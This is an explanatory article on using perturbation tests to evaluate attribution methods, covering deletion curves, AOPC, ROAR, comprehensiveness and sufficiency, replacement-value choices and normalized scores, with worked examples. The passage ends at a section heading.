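# Using perturbation to score attribution methods: deletion curves, remove-and-retrain, the linear datamodeling score and circuit ablation

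## What attribution scores claim, and why they are tested by perturbation

An attribution method gives a numerical score for how much each of many parts contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. The parts may be features of the input, such as pixels or words; training examples; or components inside the model, such as neurons. Developers use the scores to debug models, find mislabelled training data and work out which components carry out a task.

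The true contributions are unknown, so researchers mostly check attribution scores by perturbation, meaning a deliberate change to the input, the training set or the internal activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes before its output). They remove what the method scored as important and measure the effect. Four such procedures are common: deletion curves and remove-and-retrain (ROAR) for input features, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for training examples, and ablation for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections.

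### Features, training examples and components

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) puts the three kinds of attribution into one notation. For a model $f$ and an input $x$, feature $i$ gets a score $\phi_i(x)$, training example $j$ gets $\psi_j(x)$, and component $k$ gets $\gamma_k(x)$. All three scores explain the same quantity, $f(x)$. Separate research communities developed them, but with much the same techniques: perturbing the parts, taking gradients, or fitting a linear approximation.

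*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example sentence "I like this movie". A model labels it positive, and a feature attribution method scores each of the four words, usually for display as a heat map over the text. One way to get the scores is to remove each word in turn and record how far the predicted probability of "positive" falls. The equivalent for images is occlusion, which covers one patch at a time with a grey square. Gradient methods instead compute how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each feature. This takes much less computation because it needs one or a few passes through the network instead of one per feature.

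For training examples, suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog" and someone wants to know which training photographs are responsible. The direct method, leave-one-out, deletes one of them, trains a new model on the rest and compares the two models on the photograph in question. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, give the usual reading of the resulting scores: a large absolute value means a strong influence, a positive sign means that the example reinforces the behaviour, and a negative sign means that it works against it. A million training photographs would need a million retrainings, so practical methods approximate. The best-known approximation, the influence function, estimates the effect of removing example $z$ from a single trained model:

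$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ stands for the trained parameters, $\hat\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters that training without $z$ would give, $n$ for the number of training examples, $\ell$ for the loss on one example, and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The function $f$ now takes the parameters as its argument, because the input is fixed and the model changes. If $f$ is the loss on the dog photograph, a positive value means that removing $z$ from the training set would raise that loss, so $z$ was helping the model on this photograph.

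For components, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes activation patching with a grammatical example. A language model continues "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". The experimenter runs the plural version and stores the activation of one attention head (a unit that moves information between word positions), then runs the singular version with the stored activation in place of the head's own. The head's score is the resulting shift in the model's preference between "are" and "is". A large shift suggests that the head carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

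### Why nobody can supply the answer key

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes the standard case against grading a heat map by showing it to people or comparing it with words that people have marked as relevant. The paper distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. People can judge plausibility but not faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Comparison with human-marked words does not test faithfulness either, because people mark what a model ought to rely on, and attribution has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones.

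Suppose the heat map for the dog photograph highlights the grass. Either the model relies on the grass and the heat map is right, or the model relies on the dog and the heat map is wrong. A heat map that highlights the dog could also be wrong, since the model may rely on the grass. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on metrics for explanations, lays out these four cases. When the heat map looks right, the model and the attribution method are either both sound or both faulty. When it looks wrong, one of the two has failed, and we can't tell which by inspecting the heat map.

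Schuff and colleagues distinguish the two properties with a thought experiment. They start with an explanation that is both faithful and convincing, then replace the model with another that reaches the same prediction by a different route. The unchanged explanation is just as convincing, but it is no longer faithful. There is some sign of the same split in practice. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, compared several forms of text highlighting and found that explanations built from pairs of phrases did best on most measures, but showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotators and one common removal test of faithfulness.

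Attribution methods often disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A rank correlation is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones.) Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as how a method defines an absent feature and which reference input it compares against. On their account, every feature attribution method makes such assumptions, so a score reported without its reference input is an incomplete claim.

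Researchers can test the consequences of an attribution. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others. If the claim is right, erasing the highest-scoring parts should change the model's decision, and erasing the lowest-scoring parts should not. This test needs no human judgement about what the right explanation looks like, and it also works when the model's prediction is wrong. Zhang and colleagues find the same kind of check in use for all three kinds of attribution.

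Perturbation still gives indirect evidence of faithfulness. Sun's thesis describes every test of faithfulness as a proxy, because the model's decision process can't be observed directly, and lists specific problems with removing words. Removal may produce an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the model's training data, and the model's response to it may show little about how the model normally behaves. Removal may also take away context needed to interpret the remaining words, or detect only one of several ways in which a prediction can depend on a word.

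### The template

Number the parts $1, \dots, n$, whichever kind they are. A test by perturbation then needs four things:

1. a score vector $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ from the attribution method;
2. a set of interventions, each of which removes some subset $S$ of the parts and, where the model cannot run with a gap, puts a replacement value in their place;
3. a measured outcome for each intervention, for instance the drop $\Delta(S) = f(\text{all parts}) - f(\text{all parts except } S)$;
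4. a statistic that expresses how well the scores agree with the outcomes.

The four procedures fill in the template differently.

| Procedure | What the tester removes | Model | What the test takes from the scores | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion curve | Features of one input, highest score first | Fixed | Their order | Area under the curve of outputs |
| ROAR | Top-ranked features, from all the data | Retrained | Their order | Accuracy of the new model |
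| LDS | Random subsets of the training examples | Retrained | Sums of scores | Rank correlation between sums and outputs |
| Circuit ablation | Components outside the circuit, or those in it | Fixed | Membership of the circuit | How much of the behaviour survives |

A test that uses only the order of the scores is lenient. The score vectors $(4, 2, 1)$ and $(100, 2, 1)$ rank three parts identically, so they get identical deletion curves, even though they assign very different effects to the first part. A stricter test uses the scores to predict the size of the effect, usually with the sum $\hat\Delta(S) = \sum_{i \in S} a_i$, and compares the prediction with the measured $\Delta(S)$. At most one of the two vectors can predict the effects correctly.

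LDS depends on more than the order of the scores, but not on their exact values. Its predictions are sums of scores, so relative sizes matter. The vectors $(4, 2, 1)$ and $(2.5, 2, 1)$ put the parts in the same order, but only in the first does the first part outweigh the other two combined. LDS compares only the ranking of the predictions with the ranking of the outcomes, so multiplying every score by ten would change nothing.

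Testing with a fixed model measures the model whose output needs explaining, though possibly on inputs it never had to handle. Retraining on the altered data removes that mismatch but measures a different model, which may have learned to use whatever information the removal left behind. When testing the effect of training examples, there is little choice but to retrain, because the trained parameters already contain each example's effect and deleting the example afterwards doesn't change them. Deng and colleagues point out that retraining large models takes a prohibitive amount of computation, and that training is itself random, so some of the measured difference between two models comes from chance.

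### A model where removal works, and one where it does not

Suppose a model has three parts, each present (1) or absent (0), and computes

$$f = 1 + 4x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3$$

With all three parts present, the output is 6. Removing only the first part lowers it to 2, a drop of 4. Removing only the second gives a drop of 2, and removing only the third raises the output to 7, a drop of −1. These drops equal the three coefficients, and they also predict the effect of every other intervention. For example, removing the first two parts together should lower the output by $4 + 2 = 6$, and it does fall to 0. The tester could also start with nothing present, where the output is 1, and restore the first part, which would raise the output by the same 4.

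So in an additive model, it makes no difference which parts are removed together or in what order, but the replacement value still matters. The output of any linear function changes by $\sum_i w_i \Delta x_i$, where $w_i$ is the coefficient of part $i$ and $\Delta x_i$ is its distance from the reference value. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) builds its attribution method on this rule. If "removing" a part meant setting it to 0.5 instead of 0, every contribution above would halve.

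Now suppose a model has two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is present and 0 otherwise. Removing either part alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both changes it to 0.

Suppose a model outputs 1 if part A or part B of the input is present, and 0 if both are missing. The importance of A then depends on how it is tested, even though the model stays the same. Removing A from the full input changes nothing, so its importance is 0. If B is already gone, removing A lowers the output by 1, so its importance is 1. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages the effect of adding a part over all the orders in which the parts could be added. It gives A an importance of ½, because adding A changes the output only when A comes before B. A tester could also use random subsets, keeping each part with probability $p$. The average effect of A is then the probability that B is missing,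 $1 - p$, which is 0.1 when the tester keeps 90% of the parts and 0.9 when the tester keeps 10%.

No score vector can predict all three removals additively, because it would need $a_A = 0$, $a_B = 0$ and $a_A + a_B = 1$. The Shapley scores $(½, ½)$ predict the joint removal correctly and both single removals incorrectly, and $(0, 0)$ does the reverse. The assumption that fails here is that different parts of the input contribute independently of one another. Jacovi and Goldberg had identified it as an assumption behind the use of heat maps, and they deliberately decline to endorse it.

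The either-or case is probably more than a curiosity. Shrikumar and colleagues used a small network of this kind to show that perturbation and simple gradients can both give zero importance to inputs that plainly matter. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) reports an image version in which either of two patches is enough for the full prediction. A method called Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, tended to select one patch and ignore the other. Most of the other methods gave credit to both, but the paper cautions that a method that also gives credit to a patch with no effect has not really detected that these two matter.

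*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that either-or connections inside language models typically join backup paths for the same function. It also showed that removing components from a normal run recovers additive connections in full but not either-or ones. Restoring components to a corrupted run recovers both, but misses part of any connection that needs all its inputs at once. Mueller attributes the problem more broadly to counterfactual reasoning itself, because when two causes are each sufficient for an effect, the effect does not depend on either one alone.

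A poor result on a perturbation test may therefore mean that the scores misdescribe the model, or only that they describe its response to a different intervention. A good result is also ambiguous, because some attribution methods, such as occlusion and leave-one-out, are themselves perturbations. In the either-or model, a method that removes one part at a time returns $(0, 0)$, and a test that also removes one part at a time will give it a perfect score. All four procedures therefore raise the questions of whether the score measures the model or the perturbation, and whether a perturbation test can reveal faults in a method that itself works by perturbation.

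## Drawing deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve needs one input, one trained model and one set of attribution scores. Testers draw it in five steps:

1. Run the model on the intact input and record its output, usually the probability of the class it predicts. Follow that same class to the end, even if the model later comes to prefer another.
2. Rank the features from the highest score to the lowest.
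3. Put the replacement value in place of the top-ranked feature, or of a small batch of features, and record the output again.
4. Keep those features out and go on to the next ones, until nothing remains or a set number of steps is over.
5. Plot the outputs against the share of features removed, and reduce the plot to one number by taking an area.

If the features the model relies on are at the top of the ranking, the output drops early and the area under the deletion curve is small. For an insertion curve, the tester starts from an empty input and restores features from the top of the ranking down, so a good ranking makes the output rise early and the area large.

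### A four-word example

Suppose a classifier gives "I like this movie" a probability of 0.9 of being positive. Attribution method A ranks the words *like, movie, this, I*, and method B ranks them *this, movie, like, I*. Here are some invented outputs:

| Words removed | Left under order A | Output | Left under order B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | I like this movie | 0.9 | I like this movie | 0.9 |
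| 1 | I this movie | 0.4 | I like movie | 0.8 |
| 2 | I this | 0.3 | I like | 0.5 |
| 3 | I | 0.2 | I | 0.2 |
| 4 | (nothing) | 0.1 | (nothing) | 0.1 |

Under order A, the drops from 0.9 are 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, which average 0.52. Under order B, they are 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, which average 0.40. A larger average drop is better, so order A scores better. The curves differ only after the first and second removals, because both orders start with the full sentence, leave the same word after the third removal, and end with the empty sentence.

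The average output is 0.38 for A and 0.50 for B. For a single input, the average output and the average drop always add up to the starting output (0.9 here), so a large area over the curve and a small area under it are the same result.

### The standard versions

An early version is pixel flipping, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 for images with only two pixel values. They flipped pixels one at a time, in order of relevance, and tracked the classifier's output. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the idea to colour photographs, where a pixel has no opposite value to flip to. They filled 9 × 9 squares of pixels with random colours instead, and called the score the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

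$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, $L$ is the total number of removals, and the angle brackets stand for an average over images. A higher score is better. The 0.52 above comes from applying this formula to a single input with $L = 4$.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each unit, had the best AOPC on three sets of photographs. Bach, who had helped develop the method, also co-wrote the comparison. Samek and colleagues argued that the test gave the method no built-in advantage, because the test assumes only that good heat maps rank pixels by relevance, and that assumption doesn't depend on how the method divides the output.

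Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed the deletion and insertion scores in *RISE*. Each is the area under a curve that plots the class probability against the fraction of pixels changed. For deletion, they set pixels to zero until the image is blank, and a lower score is better. For insertion, they start with a blurred copy of the image and restore the sharp pixels, and a higher score is better. They start insertion from a blurred image because a classifier can mistake an oval patch of real pixels on a plain canvas for a balloon, and blurring makes this kind of mistake less likely. Blurring small regions does not work well for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in the missing detail from the surroundings.

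The RISE paper's own attribution method, also called RISE, averages a model's outputs over thousands of randomly masked copies of an image. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50 classifier, the method scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's activations and gradients, scored 0.123 and 0.677.

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) describes a photograph of an albatross with a deletion area of 0.27, which it interprets to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier completely stops recognizing the bird. This interpretation is exact only if the probability stays at 1 and then falls straight to 0. If the probability instead falls to 0.27 at the first step and stays there, the area is almost the same, even though the classifier responded very differently.

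For text, the usual scores are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, from a 2020 benchmark called ERASER by DeYoung and colleagues. They apply to a rationale $R$, which is a set of words offered as the reason for a prediction. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the definitions:

$$\text{Comp}(R) = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } R) \qquad \text{Suff}(R) = f(x) - f(R \text{ alone})$$

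A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction suffers without it, and *low* sufficiency, because it supports the prediction almost as well as the full text does. If the rationale is "like" and that word alone scores 0.7, its comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and its sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2.

To score a whole ranking, testers take the top word as the rationale, then the top two, and so on, and average the scores. Comprehensiveness is then AOPC with words in place of pixels, and sufficiency is the average drop when testers remove the lowest-ranked words first. If both use the same replacement value, these removals trace the insertion curve in reverse, because removing words from the bottom of the ranking produces the same partial texts as adding them from the top.

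Conventions vary a little. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the unperturbed point and divides by the number of features, which would change 0.52 and 0.40 to 0.65 and 0.50. The two methods stay in the same order, and for inputs of hundreds of words the values barely change.

Shanklin and colleagues show that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree about which rationale is better. For example, a model might add 0.6 to its output if word A or word B is present, and 0.4 if word C is present, so that the output is 1 with all three words.

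- The rationale {A} has a comprehensiveness of 0, because B takes over when A is missing, and a sufficiency of 0.4.
- The rationale {C} has a comprehensiveness of 0.4 and a sufficiency of 0.6.

C does better on comprehensiveness, and A does better on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither metric is the wrong measure of faithfulness. People can use a rationale to claim that the prediction depends on certain words or that those words are enough to produce it, and they have to decide which claim they are making before they test it.

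### Choices that change the score

**Step size and stopping point.** Removing two words at a time in the four-word example leaves three points on each curve, and the scores become 0.47 for A and 0.40 for B. If the tester removes three words in the first step, the methods tie at 0.50. Stopping after the first word gives 0.25 against 0.05, the widest gap. Coarse steps hide differences near the top of the ranking, while stopping early makes the score depend only on those differences. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared mainly about the most relevant regions, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues continued to the end. Small steps require more computation. Removing one pixel at a time from a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels would take about 50,000 runs of the model.

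**Probability or logit.** A classifier computes an unbounded number for each class, the logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The conversion squeezes differences near 0 and 1. In a two-class model, a fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.99 corresponds to a fall of 2.3 in the difference between the two logits, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 corresponds to only 0.4. Measured in probabilities, the second fall is eleven times as large as the first. The choice of scale can therefore change which method scores best on average over many inputs. With more than two classes, the probability of "dog" can also fall because the logit for "wolf" has risen, even if the logit for "dog" is unchanged. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) compute attributions from logits and evaluate them on probabilities, which they call common practice.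 The test then measures a slightly different quantity from the one the method explained.

**Removal order.** A tester can remove the most important features first, which tests the top of the ranking, or the least important first, which tests the bottom. In the second case, a smaller drop in the model's output is better. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other, so some testers draw both curves and report the area between them. A larger area is better.

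**A random order for comparison.** Almost any model fails once enough of the input is gone, so even a useless ranking gets a positive AOPC. Samek and colleagues therefore reported each method's score relative to that of a random order. On one of the three sets of photographs, gradient heat maps did worse than random. The researchers suggested that these photographs were unlike the classifier's training data, so the gradients described the model in a region where it had not learned properly.

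The replacement value also affects the result, sometimes enough to change which method wins.

### Tests that use the size of the scores

For their test, Samek and colleagues define a heat map as an ordered list of locations, so a deletion curve cannot support a claim that one word contributed three times as much as another.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, does test such claims. The tester draws a random change $I$, subtracts it from the input, and compares the actual change in output with the change that the scores predict:

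$$\text{Infidelity}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(a^\top I - \left[f(x) - f(x - I)\right]\right)^2\right]$$

Lower values are better. The formula multiplies each score by the size of the change in its feature, so it treats scores as effects per unit of change. For features that are either present (1) or absent (0), the effect per unit is the same as the effect of removal.

Sensitivity-n, from Ancona and colleagues, is a condition on sums. A method satisfies it if, for every set $S$ of exactly $n$ features,

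$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } S)$$

Few methods satisfy this exactly on a real network. According to the metrics catalogue kept by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the test in practice measures the Pearson correlation between the two sides (how closely their relationship follows a straight line), and a higher correlation is better.

Suppose the four features of an additive model contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A method that returns these numbers and one that doubles them have identical deletion curves. If the tester removes one feature at random, the first method has an infidelity of 0 and the second has 0.075, the mean of the squared errors. The second method also breaks the sensitivity-n condition for every $n$, yet its correlation with the true effects is 1, because multiplying by a constant doesn't change correlation. Correlation can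 fall when the proportions are wrong. A third method that returned 4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would have the same deletion curve, but its correlation over single removals would be 0.80.

Infidelity's extra strictness requires more computation. It is an average over random changes, and Iselborn and colleagues found that it varied a good deal unless they used many samples. With 640 model evaluations per explanation, the median run on their skin-lesion images took 5,714 seconds. Their own deterministic test, with 40 evaluations, took 577 seconds.

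They also found a more basic difference between the two kinds of test. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients, so it gives the effect of small changes exactly. But it scored little better than random numbers under a removal test based on ranking, because the effect of removing a feature also depends on how far the feature is from its replacement value. For example, removing a feature with a coefficient of 3 that lies 0.1 from its replacement value changes the output by 0.3, while removing one with a coefficient of 1 that lies 2 away changes it by 2. The gradient ranks the first feature higher even though removing it has the smaller effect.

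So a deletion curve gives higher scores to methods that compare the input with a reference, and lower scores to methods that correctly describe what a small change would do. Iselborn and colleagues propose a test called the directed prediction change, which still removes features in order but reverses the sign of a step's result when the feature moved in the opposite direction to the sign of its score. Purely local methods scored better on this test, although the improvement was weaker on images than on tables of credit data.

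### Why raw areas do not compare across models

Researchers also use these areas to compare models, for instance to claim that a new way of training makes a model easier to explain. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that compare AOPC scores across models, and argue that the comparison is unsound. Two linear models are enough to show the problem:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4 \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

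With all four features present, both models output 1, and the correct attribution is the list of coefficients. Under their version of the formula, which omits the unperturbed point, this attribution has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 on $f_1$ and 0.90 on $f_2$. Its sufficiency, where lower is better, is 0.50 on $f_1$ and 0.35 on $f_2$. The attribution is correct for both models, and it scores better on $f_2$ only because $f_2$ relies mostly on one feature.

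A random-order control does not fix this. Removing features in random order gives 0.625 on average in both models, so the perfect attribution beats random order by 0.125 in one model and by 0.275 in the other. Interactions between features also change the best possible comprehensiveness, which in their example is 0.60 for a model built from either-or pairs and 0.925 when both members of each pair have to be present.

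Edin and colleagues propose to rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any order of removal could reach for that model and that input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

The correct attribution now has a normalized comprehensiveness of 1 on both linear models. Finding the limits exactly means trying all $N!$ orders of $N$ features, which is feasible for about a dozen words at most. For longer texts, beam search extends each of the $B$ best partial orders by every remaining feature and keeps the best $B$, repeating until the orders are complete. This takes about $BN^2$ runs of the model, or 50,000 for a text of 100 words with $B = 5$, compared with 100 for plain AOPC.

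The limits differed widely between real language models. On the same short Yelp reviews, the highest reachable score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second.

Normalizing reordered the models far more than the attribution methods. Edin and colleagues compared the old and new orders using Kendall's rank correlation. For sufficiency on the longer Yelp reviews, the correlation was 0.47 for models and 0.97 for methods. For comprehensiveness on news articles, it was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Across five datasets, the correlation for methods never fell below 0.81. The order of the methods is stable because, on one input and one model, normalizing only shifts and stretches the scale, so it cannot change which method comes first. It can still change the order of the methods' averages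 across inputs, because each input has its own limits.

Older rankings of methods on a single model therefore mostly still hold, but older rankings of models are in doubt. Samek and colleagues noticed in 2015 that AOPC rose as a network's accuracy improved during training. They took this as a sign that heat maps might help to assess networks, but it also fits the later finding that the score partly measures the model. A normalized score of 1 means only that no other order would do better on this test. The order may still not describe how the model works, and a method can optimize the curve directly.

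### How consistent the rankings are

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) asked whether these scores are consistent enough to be trusted, using a check borrowed from psychological testing. They ranked the attribution methods on each image by AOPC or a similar score, then used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how far the rankings agreed across images. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They used one small network, trained on the 32 × 32 images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, which makes plausible-looking heat maps without using the model.

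The highest alpha was 0.48, for AOPC with the most important pixels removed first. Values below 0.65 usually count as unreliable. Alpha was this high partly because the edge detector scored low on most images, and without it alpha was 0.37. Alpha also rose with the number of removals, from 0.29 after 20 to 0.48 after 100.

The average scores over 10,000 images were very precise, so a small difference between two methods could be statistically reliable and still be a poor guide to which had the better heat map for the next image. The score is not necessarily at fault. Results varied by class, and one method may really explain frogs better while another explains trucks better. Tomsett and colleagues concluded that the model, the method and the metric are too entangled to tell where the inconsistency comes from.

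Tomsett and colleagues' other main result is harder to excuse, because the ranking of the methods reversed when they removed the least important pixels first instead of the most important. The edge detector was now among the best, and the gradient multiplied by the input, which had led the first test, came last. They offer two explanations. First, edge-like heat maps give low scores to large areas of plain colour, and painting these over with the average colour removes little information. Second, some methods also give negative scores, so evidence *against* the predicted class is removed first. Removing it can raise the model's confidence, but on most images this was already above 99% and had almost no room to rise. These methods did worse than a random order over the whole test set, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the model's confidence was 80% or less.

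Tomsett and colleagues cautioned that one small network shows only that such scores can be unreliable, and they advised others to repeat the checks on their own models and data. Several did adopt the alpha test. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) combines it with correlations between metrics to identify redundant ones. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) also proposes changes to how the classifier is trained, to make rankings more consistent across images.

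## Choosing what replaces a removed pixel or word

A deletion curve always measures the effect of one particular substitution. An image classifier built for 224 × 224 pixels needs a value at every position, so a tester who "removes" a pixel has to make it black, grey, blurred or random, or copy a value from elsewhere. Text is more flexible because a tester can delete a word, but the words after it then move up and the model receives a different sentence.

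### A ranking that reverses

In a linear model, replacing the feature value $x_i$ with $b_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's coefficient. Suppose a model has two features with $w = (3, 1)$ and no constant term, and the input is $x = (0.5, 1.2)$, so that the output is 2.7. Here are the drops under four replacements, with averages where the replacement is random:

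| Replacement | Drop from feature 1 | Drop from feature 2 | Order with the smallest deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1, 2 |
| Dataset means, (0.4, 0.2) | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2, 1 |
| A random value between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 2, 1 |
| The old value plus a random number between 0 and 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 2, 1 |

When zeros replace the removed features, the output averages 1.30 over the curve if feature 1 is removed first and 1.40 if feature 2 is removed first. When the means replace them, the averages are 2.17 and 1.93, so the correct order reverses even though the model and the input are the same.

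Both orders are valid, because feature 1 matters a lot compared with zero but very little compared with a typical input. The tester decides which comparison to make by choosing the replacement.

A replacement removes nothing if it has the same value as the original pixel. MNIST, for example, consists of white handwritten digits on a black background, and the black gaps on the left side of a 3 help distinguish it from an 8. Setting those pixels to zero leaves them black, so an attribution method that correctly marked the gaps gets no credit for it. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, advise against using zeros on black backgrounds because the network's output may not change.

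### What happens on real networks

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with eleven different replacements, keeping everything else the same. They used a ResNet-50 classifier and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The replacements included single values such as zero or the average colour, random noise, shuffled or averaged pixels from the same image, and versions of the image with scrambled spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed so much between replacements that they consider the deletion score unreliable for comparing methods. They got the same result with a vision transformer, a different kind of network.

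They also offer two propositions about linear models to show that the problem doesn't depend on the complexity of deep networks. According to the first, if removed features become zero, four methods achieve the smallest possible deletion area: gradient times input, occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference input to the real one. This is right, because all four rank the features by $w_i x_i$, which is how much the output drops when a feature is set to zero. But the proof assumes that occlusion and integrated gradients also use zero as their reference, and the methods are optimal because their reference matches the test's. If the test replaced removed features with their dataset means instead, integrated gradients would need to start from those means to stay optimal.

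The second proposition has a sign error. It states that if the tester adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature, the best methods are saliency (here, the plain gradient) and SmoothGrad (the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input). In a linear model, both return the coefficients. But the noise averages 0.5, so adding it raises the output by $0.5\,w_i$ on average, and starting with the largest coefficient produces the largest deletion area instead of the smallest, as the last row of the table shows. The proposition would hold if the tester subtracted the noise. The proof of the first proposition omits a minus sign but still reaches the right conclusion. The proof of the second follows the same steps, but its calculation has no minus sign to omit.

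Another mismatch is that, according to the appendix, the uniform noise in the experiments replaces the removed region instead of being added to it. The average drop is then $w_i(x_i - 0.5)$, as in the third row, and in that example both the gradient and the gradient times input rank the wrong feature first. The stated link between noise and gradient methods therefore does not hold, but the broader claim does, because the change from zeros to means already proves it.

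Wickstrøm and colleagues show that the choice of replacement can easily decide a published comparison. They used the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, to score three attribution methods on a small network trained on MNIST: layer-wise relevance propagation, saliency and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from randomly masked inputs.

| Attribution method | Uniform noise | Blurring |
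|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation ranks last when removed pixels are replaced with noise and first when they are blurred. Both replacements are common, so a researcher could report either ranking without surprising a reviewer.

Wickstrøm and colleagues then tried to manipulate the ranking by searching 18 combinations of replacement, step size and normalization for the one that most favoured a chosen method. On a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods come first. On ImageNet, saliency stayed first whichever method they tried to favour, although its lead over Kernel SHAP shrank from 3.8 points to 0.5 when they tried to favour Kernel SHAP. The ImageNet test used only 100 photographs.

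### The out-of-distribution objection

A photograph with a region blacked out is out of distribution for most classifiers. The 2019 paper that introduced ROAR (remove and retrain) raised the usual objection that, when the output falls, the tester can't tell whether the cause is the lost information or the unfamiliar image. ROAR therefore retrains the model on the altered data.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think that this objection is incomplete. They point out that, for one trained model, the tester's replacement of some features unambiguously caused the drop. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

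Their own argument is that when people hear that a word was important, they expect this to reflect what the model learned from its data. But training data doesn't determine how a network responds to inputs unlike any it has seen, so the response depends on the random initial weights, the order of the training examples and various settings. Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and the tester replaces a word with a special mask token. Every importance score is then $f(\text{word}) - f(\text{mask})$. The model never saw the mask during this training, so nothing it learned about sentiment determines $f(\text{mask})$. The score is still an accurate measurement of the model, but it partly reflects arbitrary factors such as the random initial weights.

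In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that blacking out parts of an image pushes a classifier's predictions towards unrelated classes and makes the classifier worse at using the parts that remain. They call this missingness bias. It also damages attribution methods that work by masking, such as LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs on randomly masked copies of the input. They found that LIME's explanations became indistinguishable from random ones.

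The same effect can give a useless heat map a good score. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) tested 14 attribution methods and, for comparison, a map of random numbers on 15 combinations of dataset and network. When they replaced removed pixels with zeros, the random map had an average deletion area of 0.302, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 0.310. This is probably because removing pixels in random order scatters black dots over the whole image, whereas Grad-CAM's order removes one compact region. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) likewise attributes the fall in output both to the loss of information in the removed pixels and to the isolation of pixels from their neighbours.

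### Removing information while keeping the image familiar

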